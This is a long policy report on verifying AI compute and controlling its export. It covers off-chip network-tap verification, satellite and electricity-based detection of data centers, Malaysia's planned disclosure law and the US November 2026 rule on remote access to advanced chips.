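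Even a perfect inspection of the licensed chips would show where they were and give some evidence of who owned them, but it would show much less about who used them over the network or what they ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers the amount and allocation of compute verifiable today or in the near future, but it is less hopeful about verifying other properties of AI development.

Baker and colleagues split the problem of checking use into two parts. A verifier must establish that an operator's declared work is what the operator says it is, and that the operator did no other work. An inspector can make some progress on the first part by reading the declared logs. The second is harder, because a forbidden job could have run without appearing in the logs.

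An inspector with full access to a data center would see trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. It nevertheless rejects the common view that digital activity is harder to verify than physical activity, noting that cryptography already verifies identities and messages across the internet. This comparison is limited because both ends of an internet connection usually want the check to work, whereas a state that breaks an agreement wants it to fail.

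### Monitoring equipment outside the chip

One proposed remedy is to leave equipment in the data center that records the work as it happens. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes a detailed version in a 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The system is meant for an agreement between rival states that do not trust each other's chips. It works outside the AI chip, so it could cover existing hardware, including the 10,000 H100s.

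1. A device called a network tap copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. This includes users' requests and the model's answers.
2. The tap turns each batch of traffic into a hash and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator receives an identical copy and can confirm that nothing else left the building.
3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a list of which job each part belongs to.
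4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
5. The operator loads the matching traffic into a sealed audit room on the same site. A changed or missing file fails at once, because it does not match its hash.
6. At least three computers from different suppliers re-run the job and compare results. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
7. If the computers agree, the room releases a minimal result, such as a confirmation that the job was as declared.

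The operator has to commit to a record of every job before it learns which ones the verifier will choose, so any false entry could be caught. The sampling formula is the same as for chips. If the verifier re-runs 3,000 randomly chosen jobs and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. Those 3,000 jobs would be a tiny fraction of the work at a site that handles millions of requests a day.

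Re-running a job exactly is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The operator would therefore have to record the exact model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic exactly for a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, and says that the software still needs to be made efficient.

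Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove cryptographically that a calculation is correct without showing its data, could eventually replace the audit room. With a published method called zkLLM, one Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, ten chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day, enough to rule out a share of false calculations above 0.28%. That would take up a thousandth of the licensed fleet's chips. But these proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, and larger models would take longer.

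A tap detects only work whose data passes through it. An operator could try to send data out by another path, such as radio signals or the power lines, so the design adds sensors and filters. The verifier could also fill the servers' memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it, which would show that no room was left for a hidden job. For a group of servers, filling the main memory would take tens of minutes and filling the disks would take hours. Baker and colleagues suggest a different check, in which the verifier uses power meters to estimate the chips' total work and compares it with the declared jobs.

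Cankaya's design is weakest for monitoring training. When a model answers users, a few hundred chips can work as a unit, and a tap on the unit's outside connection captures the requests and answers. Training can tie thousands of chips together, so the monitored area might have to include the whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the much faster links inside the cluster, which engineers have not yet shown to be practical. This limitation matters because many proposed rules, including the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, concern training.

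### What the host would have to accept

The equipment works only if nobody can tamper with it, and Cankaya does not expect seals or secure chips alone to stop a state from doing so. The system therefore depends on constant physical monitoring. The verifier would need to know who entered the data center and which devices they touched, and to watch the cables and the building's perimeter. Sensors would check for unusual radio or sound signals, and inspectors would test random samples of the monitoring equipment. Guards from different countries, or cameras, might be present all the time.

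Cankaya wants the cost to stay below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For the $250 million fleet, that means $25 million and $2.5 million. These are goals, and the real cost can't be measured because no complete system exists. A company that only wanted to buy American chips would probably find these terms excessive, but two rival governments might accept them if each feared that the other would otherwise cheat.

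Harack and colleagues propose a similar combination, with special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center, verified by all parties, where the confidential checks would run. Only one shared center would need guarding, but sensitive data would have to be sent there. Cankaya prefers an audit room at every site, so that the data never leaves. Secrets could then leak from more rooms, although each room might need only three racks of equipment.

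Neither design is ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around such equipment until researchers make substantial progress, including building the trusted computers that re-run the work. Some components have long been in commercial use. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and record its network traffic. But nobody has yet built the tamper-resistant filter that Cankaya's design needs to strip hidden signals from that traffic, and the draft does not settle how to install the taps securely and power them.

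For nuclear arms control, researchers built a system called CIVET that analyzed radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether it passed, which kept the weapon's design secret. But Cankaya notes that three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust produced only very simple chips. The design therefore gives each side its own computer and has the computers check one another.

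Governments would also need to agree on how to interpret a failed check. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. Treating every mismatch as a violation could cause false alarms that destroy the agreement, but the checks would deter nobody if operators could blame every mismatch on a fault. Cankaya suggests that the parties test the system to learn its usual errors, then agree in advance on stages of further disclosure that end in a finding of error or intent.

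## Finding sites by power use and satellite images

Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. To find others, an authority can look for signs of heavy power use. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so a large data center needs a high-capacity grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, most of which usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Like inspection, this method works on any maker's chips, but a government can use it without anyone's consent. Arms-control negotiators therefore count satellites among "national technical means", a state's own tools for monitoring other states remotely.

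### What a data center shows from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute sizes AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside it. A substation links the site to the grid. Substations are usually open yards of electrical equipment in the United States but are often indoors in China.

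| Sign | What it shows | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, foundations, roofs | How far construction has got | Satellite analysts, planning offices |
| Cooling units | Roughly how much equipment the site can run | Satellite analysts |
| Substation and grid connection | The most power the site can take from the grid | Satellite analysts, the utility |
| Electricity use | How heavily the site is working | The utility, intelligence services with access to grid data |
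| Generators and gas turbines | Planned power supply | Permit offices, satellite analysts |
| Heat | Whether the site is running | Operators of thermal satellites, intelligence services |
| Orders for transformers, generators and chillers | That somebody plans a large site | Manufacturers, customs services, intelligence services |

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 meters wide, can show cleared land and new buildings. Identifying a substation or a row of generators requires pixels of 50 cm or less, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and counting the fans on a cooling unit requires about 30 cm. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometer, and at that price, photographing all of Malaysia once, about 330,000 square kilometers, would cost around $5 million. Analysts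 therefore usually start with a news report or a permit and then buy images of a small area.

Permits can give figures that satellite images can't. An American developer normally needs an air-quality permit to install diesel generators, and the application lists how many there will be and the power of each. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest AI sites. In many other countries, such documents are not online.

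Equipment orders could give earlier warning, since a developer has to buy transformers and generators before the site can run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that governments use customs data to track key components. But factories and hospitals buy transformers and generators too, so an order is only a reason to investigate further.

Images can also suggest whether a finished building is working. In March 2026, one building at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia had cooling towers, but there was no water vapor above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May, images showed cars parked outside and the colored smears that spinning fans leave. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) took this to mean that the building was operating. It estimates that by August the campus had 170 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment using Huawei's own chips, equivalent to about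 81,000 H100s.

Thermal satellites offer a more direct test of whether a site is operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations reveals when a site goes live, but SatVu sells these images. Its newest satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that resolution would probably show useful details, and lists the method as a subject for future research.

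### From chips to megawatts

The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double the H100's own 700 watts, so a reasonable working assumption is 1.4 kilowatts (kW) for each H100-class chip:

power in MW = number of chips × 1.4 ÷ 1,000

| Chips | Power with server and cooling | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | About 1 MW | Roughly where the US remote-access rule begins to apply |
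| 10,000 | 14 MW | The licensed fleet |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Nearly twice the average US cryptocurrency mine |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, cites US government figures on 137 American cryptocurrency mines. The mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average, and the largest reach 500 MW. Large aluminum smelters also draw hundreds of megawatts around the clock. A steady load of 14 MW is therefore unremarkable on an industrial grid.

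The biggest AI sites are far larger. Epoch AI measures them by IT power, which covers servers and networks but not cooling. In September 2026 it put SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 MW, and between 27 and 30 November it raised that figure to 1,246 MW. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 times its IT power if a company like Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. At the higher ratio, the licensed fleet's 14 MW corresponds to 10 MW of IT power, so the 300 MW increase for Colossus 2 was 30 times the fleet's IT power.

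Estimating computing capacity from power use is harder because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's figures imply about 0.84 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 and about 2.1 kW at Huawei's campus. Ten megawatts would support about 11,800 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 4,800 at the second. An analyst who measured the power exactly but did not know which chips were inside could misjudge capacity by a factor of 2.5.

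### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and looks up how much heat a unit of that size typically removes. Two formulas then give the result:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × ratio of peak facility power to IT power

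The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting.

A permit for Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. According to the permit, the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. At the industry's standard conversion of 3 gallons a minute per cooling ton and 4,396 watts per ton, that equals 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

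Epoch AI has been able to check its model against a true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model matched both almost perfectly. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and says errors could in theory reach a factor of two.

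These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. A fairer test would use sites not used in the adjustment. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. When analysts mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Using several sources helps to catch such errors. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147.

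With an error of a factor of 1.4, a licensed fleet of 10,000 chips drawing 14 MW could look like anything from 10 to 20 MW, or about 7,000 to 14,000 chips. More precise estimates would still not give the number of chips installed, because cooling equipment indicates only how much a building could run. If the operator shipped out 2,000 of the chips, the fans and generators would remain.

### Checking what companies claim

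Satellite images are better at showing whether a building exists and is ready. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the developer Khazna announced in October 2024. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

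Export officials could use the same comparison. If BIS licensed 10,000 chips for a building that still had no roof when they were due to arrive, it would have reason to ask where the chips were going. This would help detect diversion during shipping, which remote checks miss. As Ajman shows, a delay would not prove smuggling, because construction schedules often slip.

Aerial photographs exposed a permit breach at the first Colossus site, also in Memphis. The developer, xAI, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12. Few export violations are as easy to photograph as these turbines, which stood in the open near residents who were already watching the site.

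### How small a site can go unnoticed

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They assume such a site draws about 10 MW. At the 1.4 kW per chip assumed here, 10 MW would power about 7,100 chips, so the licensed fleet would be only slightly above that threshold.

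They base this on how cooling changes with size:

- With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the building itself may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, against 43% of larger ones, so the combination stands out.
- With 1,000, ordinary air-cooled chillers are enough. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same kind, and about 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers. A region with 100,000 such buildings would have about 3,000 to rule out.
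- With 100, everything fits into a 12-meter container, cooled by units like those on 43% of US commercial buildings.

The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin because it comes from one open-source program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four smaller ones, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. It therefore provides little evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

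Recognizing a data center in a satellite image is easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown sites, and most useful for data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW. Epoch AI says it probably misses many sites under 100 MW. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The remaining compute is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and still mostly covers the United States.

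Smaller groups of chips may share a building with offices or ordinary servers, with nothing distinctive visible from outside. Even some large sites lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

Deliberate hiding would make detection even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. They base a rough ceiling on hidden chips on production figures. Epoch AI had traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

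Whether analysts can find smuggled chips depends largely on whether the owners spread them out. At 1.4 kW each, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would draw about 650 MW. In one place, they would form one of the world's larger AI sites, comparable to DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, which Epoch AI puts at 473 MW of IT power. If the owners divided them into groups of 1,000, they would fill 466 sites of 1.4 MW each, and satellite analysts would probably notice none of them.

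Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", because covert sites are hard to find and training might be spread across many data centers. They give the example of a participating site with 5,000 chips, which would draw only about 7 MW if the chips were H100s. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six main layers of verification.

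Satellites would still be needed if chips were tracked, because tracking cannot locate chips hidden before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the two methods complement each other over time. If an agreement reliably tracked every new chip, its parties would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement started.

### The effect of more efficient chips

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since 2024 the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months and its computing capacity every seven months. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each megawatt every year. If that continued, the computing that the licensed fleet does with 14 MW today would need about 5 MW in three years, well below the size at which analysts can expect to spot a site.

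A limit on the largest training runs would apply to sites that are becoming easier to see, because developers are adding power faster than chips are becoming more efficient. But a limit meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach would apply to smaller and smaller sites, which are harder to see.

### What utilities and host states can report

A utility has better information than a satellite analyst because it meters the electricity. Data centers stand out in its records as high, nearly constant loads, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Some utilities publish details, as Memphis Light, Gas and Water did when it gave the location and capacity of substations serving xAI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that outsiders would have to obtain grid data by espionage in a country that will not cooperate. Utility meters also do not record power that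 a site generates itself, such as from the turbines in Memphis.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a planned law would require data centers to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the government was still weighing the law. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reported that the government expects to present a data center bill to Parliament in 2027.

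Johari was concerned that companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to the national news agency Bernama. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* relays that account and adds that 55 of 117 approved data center projects had begun operating. Operators will also have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use. This should discourage them from reserving far more than they need, making reservations a better guide to what they plan to run.

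With both numbers, an official could check whether a site draws enough power for the chips it declares. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that the actual power draw of chips varies and that the plan lacks physical audits. A rough calculation for the licensed fleet shows how much the variation matters. Epoch AI says data centers typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average:

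| Chips still on site | Capacity | Expected average use |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 8.4–11.2 MW |
| 8,000 | 11.2 MW | 6.7–9.0 MW |
| 5,000 | 7 MW | 4.2–5.6 MW |

An average of 8.7 MW would be consistent with either a full fleet or one missing 2,000 chips. The site's use would necessarily fall below the range for a full fleet only if more than 2,500 chips were gone. Power data could therefore expose an operator that had re-exported half its chips, but they could not replace a count. Monthly figures would be more sensitive, because a sudden drop of a fifth at one site would stand out even if the average looked normal. But a quiet month or a lost customer could cause the same drop, so an official would still have to send someone to check the site.

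Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that the plan would require operators to declare only the chips covered by US export controls, but the electricity figure would presumably cover the whole site. If Huawei chips or ordinary servers shared the building, the figure would include their consumption too, and comparing it with the declarations would be of little use unless the operator metered the declared chips separately.

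Neither satellites nor power meters can show whose work the chips are doing. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data center in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Megaspeed says it takes its export-control obligations extremely seriously, and Johari said agencies were still verifying the facts about Speedmatrix. If the report is right, the chips were in a visible building where a satellite analyst would expect to find them.

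In late November the ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said operators had never had to disclose such information, and that confidentiality agreements bound most of them. Colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other firms' machines, may themselves have little idea who ultimately uses the equipment.

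## Oversight through cloud providers

A cloud provider controls the chips, signs a contract with each customer and meters the customer's use, so it knows who is paying, while a colocation company may not know whose work runs in its building. Regulators call the cloud provider's business infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Since 2023, American officials have tried to use providers to gather information and exert control. The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 requires licenses for large rentals to Chinese companies at data centers abroad.

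### What providers can see

Providers collect much of what regulators want simply to send bills and keep their networks running:

| Information | How the provider gets it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Registration papers, contract | The real owner, or a client behind the customer |
| Payment | Bank transfers, invoices | Who supplied the money |
| Number and type of chips | The provider assigns them | Chips the customer rents elsewhere |
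| Duration and intensity of use | Billing meters | What the chips computed |
| Network pattern | Traffic counters in the data center | The content of the traffic |

A provider can partly infer what a customer is doing from its network traffic. If hundreds of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, the customer is probably training a model. A stream of short requests from outside suggests that the customer is running a finished one. But a weather simulation can also keep hundreds of chips exchanging data for weeks, so a provider that relied on traffic alone would make mistakes.

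Cloud providers usually do not see a customer's code, data or purpose. Many customers rent whole machines and install their own software, and contracts and privacy law limit what a provider may look at. Of the five things an authority may need to know, a provider can normally report where the chips are, who owns them, which customer is renting them and how heavily they are used, but it cannot reliably report what they run.

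Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS, argue that controls on providers need not sacrifice privacy, because providers already record use for billing. That is true of a rule about how much compute a known customer uses, but not of a search for one customer behind many accounts. Tang and Tran expect that such a search would require providers to compare the timing of access, payment details, identity records and how jobs are organized. Most of the people whose records they compared would be lawful users, such as academics and startups.

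### The case for working through providers

An exporter loses control of a chip once it ships, but a cloud provider can reduce or end a customer's access at any time and can recheck the customer's identity during the contract. Heim and Egan base their argument on this difference. A government could tighten or relax the conditions of access as risks changed, without having to recover any hardware.

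The difference can be large. Suppose a barred customer runs 2,000 of the 10,000 licensed H100s at 40% of peak speed. If it rents them under a false name and the provider finds out after 30 days, the customer will have run about 2 × 10^24 operations. If it gets the same chips from smugglers and runs them for four years, it will have run about 10^26, nearly 50 times as many.

Ending a rental does not, however, take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied out. Providers also earn money from the customers they are supposed to screen, so a government that relies on them needs some way to check that they screen carefully.

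Heim and Egan proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, modeled on banking, that would require cloud providers to establish who their customers are and who owns those customers. The rule would apply only to very large users. Among those users, they wanted to bar named organizations, such as those on the Entity List, rather than whole countries. They expected a general ban to weaken American providers, encourage China to develop its own chips and send customers to countries with looser rules.

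### From the KYC proposals to the remote-access rule

Heim and Egan were responding to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for American cloud providers within about three months. Providers would have to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, which the order initially defined as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their customers.

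Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. In February 2026, Tang and Tran still described cloud services as lacking a dedicated control regime.

The AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide license requirement of January 2025, regulated cloud companies through their construction of data centers. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it made exceptions for close allies and small orders, and a cloud company could apply for a single authorization to build in many countries. Companies with the broadest authorization had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, in the press release *Department of Commerce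 Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).

As a result, Chinese companies could still rent abroad for another 18 months. BIS's January 2026 conditions for selling some chips to China require the Chinese buyer to screen its customers for unauthorized remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Data centers in third countries had no comparable duty until November.

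### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center abroad that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips involved. BIS decides applications case by case.

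An operator that starts renting above the threshold after delivery needs its own license, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the hardware. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

Several provisions determine what counts toward the threshold:

- Linked data centers count together. Morrison Foerster describes them as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough. An operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings that it runs as one system.
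- Indirect access counts too. A data center may rent to a Singapore company that trains models for a Chinese one, or that supplies a Chinese company with models. According to Holland & Knight, BIS considers both arrangements to be access "for" the Chinese company.
- Commercial recommender systems do not count if the data center provides the computing only for that purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exclusion covers tools that rank, filter or suggest products or content, but not systems that generate new content.

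The BIS rule leaves some doubt about whether customers' computing power is counted separately or together. Its introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while WilmerHale describes the total that covered companies receive at a site. Two unrelated Chinese customers renting 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if BIS counted them together.

The recommender exclusion depends on what the customer uses the chips for, which a provider usually cannot see. A retailer could rent chips to recommend products and then use some of them to train a chatbot, and the billing records might look much the same. A provider will have to rely on the customer's declaration unless it also gets permission to inspect the software.

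Data centers already renting above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The old rules still apply to chips already on their way to a buyer if the shipment arrives within 30 days.

The rule presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data center cannot or will not answer questions about its customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This gives the supplier a reason to press the data center for information that BIS itself could not easily demand from a foreign company.

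The separate license requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries applies regardless of how the chips are used. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, but BIS's summary includes only the first five. BIS will consider how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators when deciding these license applications.

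Under the five-country requirement, companies that sell to buyers with an American parent only have to file monthly reports. Those buyers are still subject to the limit on rentals. An American cloud company could import 10,000 H100s into Malaysia without a license, but it would need a license to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS did not translate the threshold into numbers of chips. A second law-firm analysis published by National Law Review (2026) does so for several products:

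| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

For the licensed fleet, 758 chips are 95 servers, or 7.6% of the total. The threshold represents about the same computing speed whichever chip a data center uses. Dividing 12 million by a bit length of 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 7.5 × 10^17. If a customer kept chips at the threshold running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, they would perform:

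7.5 × 10^17 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

A training run of 10^26 operations is about 43 times as large. At the same rate, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete it and about 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25. All 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 in just under ten months.

The threshold is therefore far too low to single out the largest training runs, and WilmerHale calls it notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review, while 758 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each.

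BIS has reason to set the limit this low because it wants to restrict the running of advanced models as well as their training, and a company can serve many users with a few hundred chips. A low limit also makes it harder for customers to stay under it by dividing their work among providers. But it is a burden for smaller Chinese customers whose projects are harmless and for BIS, which has to judge their applications.

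The 2026 rule also differs from the 2023 executive order in its measure, which is the capacity that customers can use rather than the operations that went into a model. A provider knows that capacity when it signs the contract, but can total the operations only as the work proceeds. A capacity limit is therefore easier to check in advance, but it treats a customer that leaves its chips idle most of the time like one that trains on them around the clock.

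### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS previously held that renting out computing capacity was not an export, a position it took in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies built their compliance systems around this position.

The November rule does not directly contradict the old opinion because it attaches the license to the hardware. The seller needs permission to ship chips for a certain use, and a later change to that use counts as a new transfer. WilmerHale still sees the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, because in practice BIS would be licensing a service that foreign companies provide. The firm adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend the statute, apparently believing that it needed one.

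That bill is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could license remote access directly and punish violations (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion version. As of 18 November the bill had not become law, and it faces the same 3 January deadline as the whistleblower bill.

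The House Select Committee on China, which supports the bill, presented it as a clarification that export law already covers cloud computing, rather than a grant of new power to BIS. BIS similarly says that its own regulations already cover some remote use. Since November 2023 they have required a license for advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says that this always included chips in a data center where such an entity was the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute.

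This reading applies to rentals of any size. If a data center in Thailand bought 400 H100s in 2024 to rent 300 of them to one Chinese company, the sale may have needed a license even though the rental was less than half of the new threshold. BIS has asked companies that violated the requirement, as it now interprets it, to disclose the violations voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals contestable, and a company that had relied on the 2009 opinion would have an obvious defense.

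BIS's legal authority seems strongest when it licenses a new shipment, because export law plainly covers the movement of chips. Its authority is weaker over a foreign operator that already had its chips and signs a new customer. It is weaker still for the 90-day provision, since WilmerHale finds that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. An operator that expects to buy more American chips may comply anyway, because BIS can refuse future shipments without having to establish its authority over past rentals.

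The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, even when a Chinese company rents them, because National Law Review notes that chips in an American data center have not been exported. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that conditions on overseas data centers were "quite doable", because the government can attach them to the export. They found foreign use of American data centers legally harder to control. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer basis for doing so.

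### Hidden owners

A provider that checks only the name on the contract will miss a Chinese company renting through a subsidiary or an intermediary. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese-linked users have already hidden their identities this way in countries with permissive rules.

BIS expects data centers to check both direct and indirect ownership and control, so a minority owner who runs the company can matter as much as a majority shareholder. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. These expectations, together with the presumption of knowledge, make it risky for a seller to accept vague answers.

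The presumption works best against a customer that refuses to answer. It is much less effective against one that gives false answers, since a false but complete file may satisfy both the data center and the seller. The size of the rental can be a warning sign. At $25,000 a chip, a customer at the threshold is asking to rent hardware worth about $19 million, and a newly registered company with no products or staff should have trouble explaining why it needs that much.

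Indirect customers are harder to find. A Malaysian company may have Malaysian owners, pay its own bills and train a model that it then supplies to a firm in Shenzhen. The provider's identity checks would be accurate but would miss the forbidden access. To detect it, the provider would have to ask about its customer's clients, and BIS would probably need contracts, messages or an informant to prove that anyone knew about it.

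### Customers spread over several providers

A customer could also rent from several unrelated companies and stay below the threshold at each. A training run of 10^26 operations, completed in 90 days at 40% of peak speed, would require about 32,500 H100s. Splitting them over the ten clusters that Tang and Tran's working group considered would put about 3,250 in each, more than four times the BIS threshold. To stay below the threshold at each site, the customer would need at least 43 separate data centers.

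Training one model across 43 sites would be very difficult with present methods, which developers have used only for much smaller models. Running a finished model that way is easier, because each user's request can go to a different site. The low threshold therefore guards better against dividing up training than against dividing up the running of a finished model.

The provision on linked data centers works well when one company runs all the sites. If a customer spreads its work over three unrelated providers, each sees only its own share. BIS might argue that the customer's software had linked the sites, but the providers would not necessarily know about the link. BIS can also notify a company individually that it needs a license for particular items or destinations, but it must first learn that something is wrong. The monthly reports will not help much, since they cover sales to American-owned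 buyers in the five countries, not cloud providers' customers.

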